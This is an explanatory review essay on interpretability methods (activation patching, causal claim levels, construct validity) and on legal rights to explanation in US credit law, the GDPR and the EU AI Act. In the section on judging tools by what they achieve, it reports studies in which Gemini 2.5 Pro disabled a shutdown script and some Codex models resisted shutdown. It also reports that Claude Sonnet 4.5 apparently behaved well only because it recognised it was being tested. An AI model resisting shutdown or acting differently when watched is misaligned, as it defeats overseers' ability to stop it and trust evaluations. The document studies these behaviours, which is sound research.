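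The score is the sum of the second and third numbers. A refused applicant has (2, 0, 1) and scores 1, while an admitted one has (0, 0, 0) and scores 0. Researchers use a technique called activation patching to copy part of the model's activity on the refused applicant into its run on the admitted one. They choose a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, so the patch adds the average of the refused applicant's first two numbers, (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, to each of the admitted applicant's first two. Her numbers become (1, 1, 0), and her score rises to 1, the same as the refused applicant's.

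Researchers may wrongly conclude that the model refuses people for missing appointments, because the direction tracks missed appointments and patching it reproduces the refusal. The patch moved information from a number the model ignores into one it normally never uses, and left the clumsy writing unchanged. Patching each number separately would have exposed the mistake, because only the third number changes the score. The researchers' conclusion assumes that patching doesn't open an unused route, and they can't test that assumption by measuring the size of the effect.

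Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers they hand-picked from several branches of the field. None had a section stating them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support, and three did so partially. The other two, which were mainly about how the methods fail, distinguished the metric from causal support.

A larger audit of 30 papers, with two coders, also found no dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. The smaller audit's result of zero out of ten is therefore better evidence than the larger audit's zero out of 30, even though it comes from a single coder and a small sample. The larger audit counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.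 On whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, the coders' agreement was only 26% of the possible improvement over chance. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the audit's categories are unclear.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy identifies it. In the main text, authors should number their assumptions, say what would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need these statements. Lin and Liu reply that the requirements don't apply to anyone who avoids causal language. They also acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate.

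For the agency's model, the list would have to include the assumption that this feature tracks disengagement and not gaps in the calendar. Readers would then know what to doubt, but someone would still have to test the assumption.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity that would answer their question, which statisticians call the estimand. They then sort questions by the three levels of causal reasoning described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

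| Level | Question | What the answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusing? | Refusal can be read off this layer | Whether this layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works against new tricks |
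| Counterfactual | The model answered a harmful request. Would it have refused with different activations? | The change would have produced a refusal in this case | Whether it would do so in other cases |

Association compares P(refuse | h) with P(refuse), where h is the model's activations. Intervention replaces the first term with P(refuse | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that researchers set the activations instead of observing them. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For example, a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations doesn't show that changing those activations would change the answer. Barez and colleagues include both levels in their definition of a feature, which must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. They add that a feature may be only one of several representations of that concept.

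An applicant who asks why she was refused is asking about a single case, so her question is at the third level. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a narrow question about one run, since researchers can give the model the same file again, change one activation and leave the rest of the computation intact. But the applicant may want to know whether she would have got a place if she had kept her appointments. Keeping them would also have changed the letters and notes in her file, and no one can work out exactly how by editing activations.

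Even evidence at the right level may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They see the same problem in naming features. If the honest texts in a researcher's examples are also the formal ones, a feature that separates them from the rest could be called "honesty" or "formality", so the name depends on the examples as well as the feature. To choose between the two names, the researcher needs texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest. Their advice also fits the "truth" probes that turned out to track whether a city and a country belonged together.

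Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checking, labeled 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how often wording goes beyond the evidence. By its labels, 53.5% of the claims it could score were stated at a higher level than their methods supported, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, repeated the exercise and produced figures from 34% to 66%.

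The study's figures depend heavily on how a few verbs are classified. The labelling instructions place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A researcher who followed the checklist could therefore be marked down in the study. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a judgment of the findings themselves, and say that many authors use "encodes" to mean only "can be read from".

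Lamsiyah and colleagues set separate standards for a feature's description. A few chosen examples are weak evidence for it. Correct predictions of when the feature is active on unseen texts are better evidence, and the strongest evidence comes from texts chosen to make the description fail and from comparisons with similar features. These harder tests matter because *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds no consistent way to tell from a description whether a feature will behave as expected. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model may give a fluent name to words that merely occur together, so it compares its labels with ones people wrote independently.

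### A protocol for measures made from text

The most detailed procedure for testing meaning comes from *The Proxy Presumption*, which concerns measures built from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers often take the distance between two embeddings and call it "novelty" or "creativity". But suppose each embedding had one part, c, for the construct and another, z, for everything else, such as topic and style. The squared distance between texts 1 and 2 would then be:

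‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

A squared distance of 10 between two embeddings could be 9 from a new idea and 1 from new jargon, or the reverse. Real embeddings aren't even divided into these parts. *The Proxy Presumption* proves that, under standard assumptions, a model trained only to fit the texts could fit them equally well with its axes rotated, so training doesn't determine which axis is the construct.

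Its Construct Validity Protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list what might be mistaken for it, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct. Independent experts then check whether the measure ranks these texts plausibly and which cues seem to affect its rankings.

In the second phase, researchers design the measure to depend less on anything other than the construct. They can replace names with placeholders, or remove from the embedding whatever predicts the topic. They can also have a language model rewrite each text without signs of the construct, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. If the agency scored letters for disengagement, the rewritten letter would keep the spelling mistakes but not the signs of reluctance. A difference near zero would suggest that something other than reluctance produced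 the score.

The third phase is a set of "validity cards", which report:

- whether scores survive small changes, such as switching to a similar embedding model
- whether they agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings
- how much of the score topic, style and length can predict, and whether the score still adds anything to them
- whether it separates the texts that experts called high and low
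- whether it predicts outcomes that the construct should affect

*The Proxy Presumption* tests the first and third cards on a score for gratitude in short comments that people had labelled by emotion. Eight versions of the score agreed well, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the score's variation, but topic explained 78%, which is a warning sign under the protocol. Adding the score to the topic and style variables still raised the chance that a grateful comment ranked above a non-grateful one, from 96.6% to 98.3%.

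The 78% is hard to interpret. The topic variables came from word frequencies, so they probably capture words such as "thanks", which are signs of gratitude as much as of topic. The test can't show which words belong to the construct, and it can't detect an error that is also in the labels. *The Proxy Presumption* mentions toxicity classifiers that agree with human raters partly because both wrongly flag African American English.

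Still, such tests would improve on current practice. *The Proxy Presumption* reviews 17 influential papers, of which 11 reported solid evidence that their measure was stable, but none fully showed that it was distinct from things like topic and style.

### Whether someone always has to judge

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no formal method can remove this kind of decision. Causal inference starts from well-defined variables and can't supply them. In an example the essay borrows from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period. Likewise, a claim that part of a network "causes the model to be truthful" depends on what counts as truthful, which researchers decide by looking at examples.

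The essay supports this with a series of corrections made between 2022 and 2025. One method seemed to locate where a language model stores facts, but later studies found that the location didn't predict where editing a fact worked best, and that edits at random locations could work just as well. Other researchers reported that patches can open routes the model doesn't normally use, and others replied that those results were artifacts of the experiment. The essay's author, who contributed to one such correction, thinks better interventions won't end the cycle, because a person always has to judge whether the result means what the researchers say.

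The proposed remedy is to define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model label the samples using those definitions, and have people check each sample's labels. Researchers should publish this procedure, which the author considers more valuable than the code.

One commenter asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, might avoid the subjectivity. Another replied that the scientist still chooses the data and the algorithm. The author agreed and added that these methods make their own assumptions, for example about independence or distance, which people test on cases where they already know what looks right. The author thinks this doesn't discredit science, as long as researchers share the subjective parts of their work as well as the mathematics.

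The argument is persuasive about choosing variables, but "irreducibly subjective" overstates what follows from it. Once researchers define disengagement, whether the feature becomes more active when someone adds two cancellations made by the agency is an empirical question. A language model that applies the definition consistently can also be consistently wrong, for instance by treating clumsy letters as signs of disengagement.

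The essay uses John Snow's work as its model of good practice. In 1854 he traced cholera to its source by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. The essay proposes checking a hundred labelled files, but this would only show whether readers agree that the files sound disengaged. Following Snow's example would mean phoning the applicants to find out whether they were disengaged.

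### Judging tools by what they achieve

Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach avoids some of these disputes by testing whether a tool helps with a measurable task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a larger goal, such as detecting a deceptive model, and then a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it. They regret spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, because they couldn't say how a smaller error would help. They learned more by testing their prediction that probes built on autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

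A simple task can also correct a misleading name. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had maths problems to finish and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like resistance to shutdown, but the model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers could test this without looking inside the model, by telling it that shutdown took priority over the maths. It then always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instruction.

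But proxy tasks are also operationalizations, so they need validating too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, warns that the harder researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from its goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the whole approach "quietly broken". Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail to meet the goal.

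Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. That rate measures hidden misalignment only if the direction represents awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues say the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. They doubt that this happened but say researchers should check.

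They recommend regularly looking for ways a proxy task could mislead, and replacing it when it does, so their disagreement with the other authors is smaller than it seems. The pragmatic approach is a good way to discard tools that don't work, but researchers still have to establish what the remaining tools worked on.

### One claim at three strengths

"The model refused her because she was disengaged" could mean at least three things, each of which requires more evidence than the last.

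The most modest claim is about the model's arithmetic, for example, "When we reduced this pattern of activity in the run on her file, her score fell from 2.0 to 1.5, below the cut-off of 1.6." To support it, researchers need to rerun the model on her file, report what they changed and what they held fixed, and compare the result with the effects of equally large changes in other directions. If they use a sparse autoencoder, they should add only the intended change to the original activations, because replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would change the computation in other ways too. They don't need to name the pattern, but this test alone doesn't show that the model normally reaches its decisions this way.

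A stronger version names the feature: "The model refused her because a feature that tracks signs of disengagement was active." The researchers then have to define those signs and show that the feature follows them in files they did not use to find it. These should include misleading files, such as those of keen applicants who write badly or whose appointments the agency cancelled. The feature should also respond the same way to equally disengaged people from different groups. The researchers also have to test separately, as in the example with three numbers, whether the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes.

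The original sentence is about the applicant herself, so it requires everything above, plus evidence that the signs in the files come from disengagement. The agency could gather that evidence by interviewing a sample of applicants and tracing how their entries came about. For this applicant, someone also has to find out why she missed her appointments. If her letters went to an old address, the statements about the arithmetic and the feature could both be true even if she wanted the place as much as anyone who got one.

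## Who needs the explanation and what the law asks of it

To win an appeal, the refused applicant would have to dispute the claim that she was disengaged. A developer who suspects a bug might need only the claim about the model's arithmetic. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) says that a rejected loan applicant and a data scientist debugging the same model need fundamentally different explanations. If so, they may face different obstacles, and whether complexity or unclear inputs limit explanation more may depend on who needs the explanation.

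### Four people with different questions

A developer's first obstacle is usually the model's complexity. She has the training data and can often ask a colleague what a column means, but she may struggle to see what the model does with the data. The pneumonia researchers, for example, found the asthma pattern by reading a model. A readable model isn't always necessary, since Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the health algorithm's bad target without one. There are also columns that colleagues can't explain, such as Rotterdam's language code.

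A professional deciding a case has less time but often knows more about the people involved. The child-welfare screeners' main problem was unclear features, even though their model was simple. A doctor choosing a treatment may instead lack evidence about what would happen without it, as in the asthma case.

Scientists studying the world face the same problem more generally. Sullivan argues that the first obstacle is missing evidence about causes. Even the agency's readable formula gave weight to youth, which had no effect, though in that case the cause was a noisy input.

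Someone contesting a decision may never reach these obstacles, because nobody tells her what data the model used. Once she knows, what the entries mean probably matters most. The London patients who had never heard about their appointments could object to being recorded as absent even if they didn't understand the model. But a complex model makes it harder to know which entry to dispute.

These comparisons draw on different systems, so some of the differences may come from the systems rather than the users. The ranking is best supported for the scientist, where it follows partly from the mathematics, and least supported for the professional.

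Technical standards for explanations largely pass over the meaning of inputs. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues collect five criteria from the literature:

- how complex the explanation is
- how closely it matches the model
- how well it predicts the real outcome in new cases
- whether similar cases get similar explanations
- whether it is equally faithful for different groups

A typical measure of complexity counts the conditions in a rule. "Refused because spending consistency was below 40" has only one condition, so it rates as very simple even if no reader knows what spending consistency is. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues add that researchers should test explanations on users, which could reveal that they don't understand the term.

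### A reason the applicant cannot interpret

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and gives "spending consistency" as the main reason. Its software scores this from 0 to 100 using her bank transactions, and the score falls when her weekly spending varies. Her score is 31, which could result from impulse buying, a broken boiler, or taking turns with a partner to pay for groceries.

A law could require the lender to name the variable, to say how the lender calculates it, or to say what the value indicates about her, but only the last requirement would address the boiler.

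### Specific reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they were refused because they had not lived in the area long or had recently changed jobs, according to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

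The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act, requires less. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

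In the old credit-scoring table that Selbst and Barocas describe, an applicant who had lived at her address for two years scored 12 points less than someone who had just moved in. If she were refused credit and the reason given was "length of residence", she would probably think she hadn't lived there long enough.

Lenders often turn a score into a short list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. Under the commentary, the lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who just passed or of all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and the woman scores 180:

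| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80 | 75 | 110 |
| Income | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| Length of employment | 35 | 37 | 40 |
| Spending consistency | 20 | 42 | 40 |
| **Total** | **180** | **202** | **245** |

Compared with applicants who narrowly got a loan, she falls short by 22 points on spending consistency, 3 on income and 2 on length of employment. Payment history isn't a reason, because she did better on it than they did. Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfalls are 30 points on payment history and 20 on spending consistency. The lender may use either method, so two letters with different main reasons could both comply. She would understand the main reason in the second letter, payment history, but she already does better on it than the average applicant who narrowly got a loan.

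With a neural network, the lender would have to rely on attribution software instead of points.

The commentary requires only that the lender name "spending consistency" as a reason. It nearly addresses this case when it says that a lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. This rule protects the applicant from false reasons, but the lender can still give her one that is uninformative.

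The CFPB gave more guidance on complex models in two circulars, which its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms, though it too repeated that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted. A 2023 circular on the standard forms came closer to the woman's case. It said that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason if a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped or what she bought. The Act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons whatever model they use, but the bureau no longer endorses this stricter reading of "specific".

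The regulation changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its effects. If spending consistency lowered the scores of one ethnic group, the lender would still have to name it as a reason, but the woman could no longer use this regulation to object to that effect alone.

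PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices. It adds that when a lender refuses a borrower because of her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

Colorado will soon require more disclosure of data. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there must, from 1 January 2027, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies. If that data includes the transactions behind the 31, the woman could find the boiler among them. If the bank shows her only the 31, she learns little. Even if she sees the transactions, the right to correct errors may not help her, because they could all be accurate.

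### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. Lawyers long debated whether this was a right to an explanation. The leading judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month.

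A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough, including that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

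CK went back to court, where the judges saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The information it gave her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to her refusal. Her first obstacle was therefore an explanation that was easy to understand but apparently did not describe the decision, rather than complexity or an unclear input.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

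The EU court instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Disclosing an algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. But a company can't use complexity as an excuse not to explain, and people must be able to understand which of their personal data it used.

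The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It also ruled that Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Under this judgment, the phrase "spending consistency" alone would probably not be enough, because it doesn't tell the woman which of her data the lender used. She could also argue from the purpose of the right, which the court said is mainly to let people express their views and contest decisions. It is hard to contest a number without knowing what it measures, which is a good argument for requiring the lender to say how it calculates the variable, although the court did not discuss a case like hers. A lender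 might instead rely on the court's suggestion about counterfactuals and tell her that a spending consistency of 60 would have got her the loan, but she still wouldn't know how to reach 60.

The judgment doesn't require the lender to find out what her 31 indicates, and even a complete account of how the lender reached the refusal wouldn't establish that it was justified. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, but here the transactions and the calculation may both be right. In many such cases, the GDPR also gives her the right to have a person review the decision and hear her side, which helps her more. She can then explain about the boiler, if the lender has told her enough to realise that it matters.

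### The AI Act and its uncertain starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help someone refused by a loan officer who considered a score but made the final decision, a case the GDPR right may not cover. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

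The text does not require organisations to define their variables, so a lender could argue that "spending consistency" is a main element and that naming it is enough. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also guide the reading of Article 86, and that explanations should go further and cover the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. That reading fits the word "meaningful", but it is a campaigning organisation's position, not a ruling. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines, warning that the right could otherwise become a formality.

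It is also unclear when the right began to apply, or whether it has yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but days earlier the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

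Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also lists the classification rules as delayed. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

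The applicant's reading seems somewhat better. The recitals of the amending law, on EUR-Lex, justify the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. A lender can explain a refusal without either. But the amended text doesn't settle the question, so until a court does, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR.
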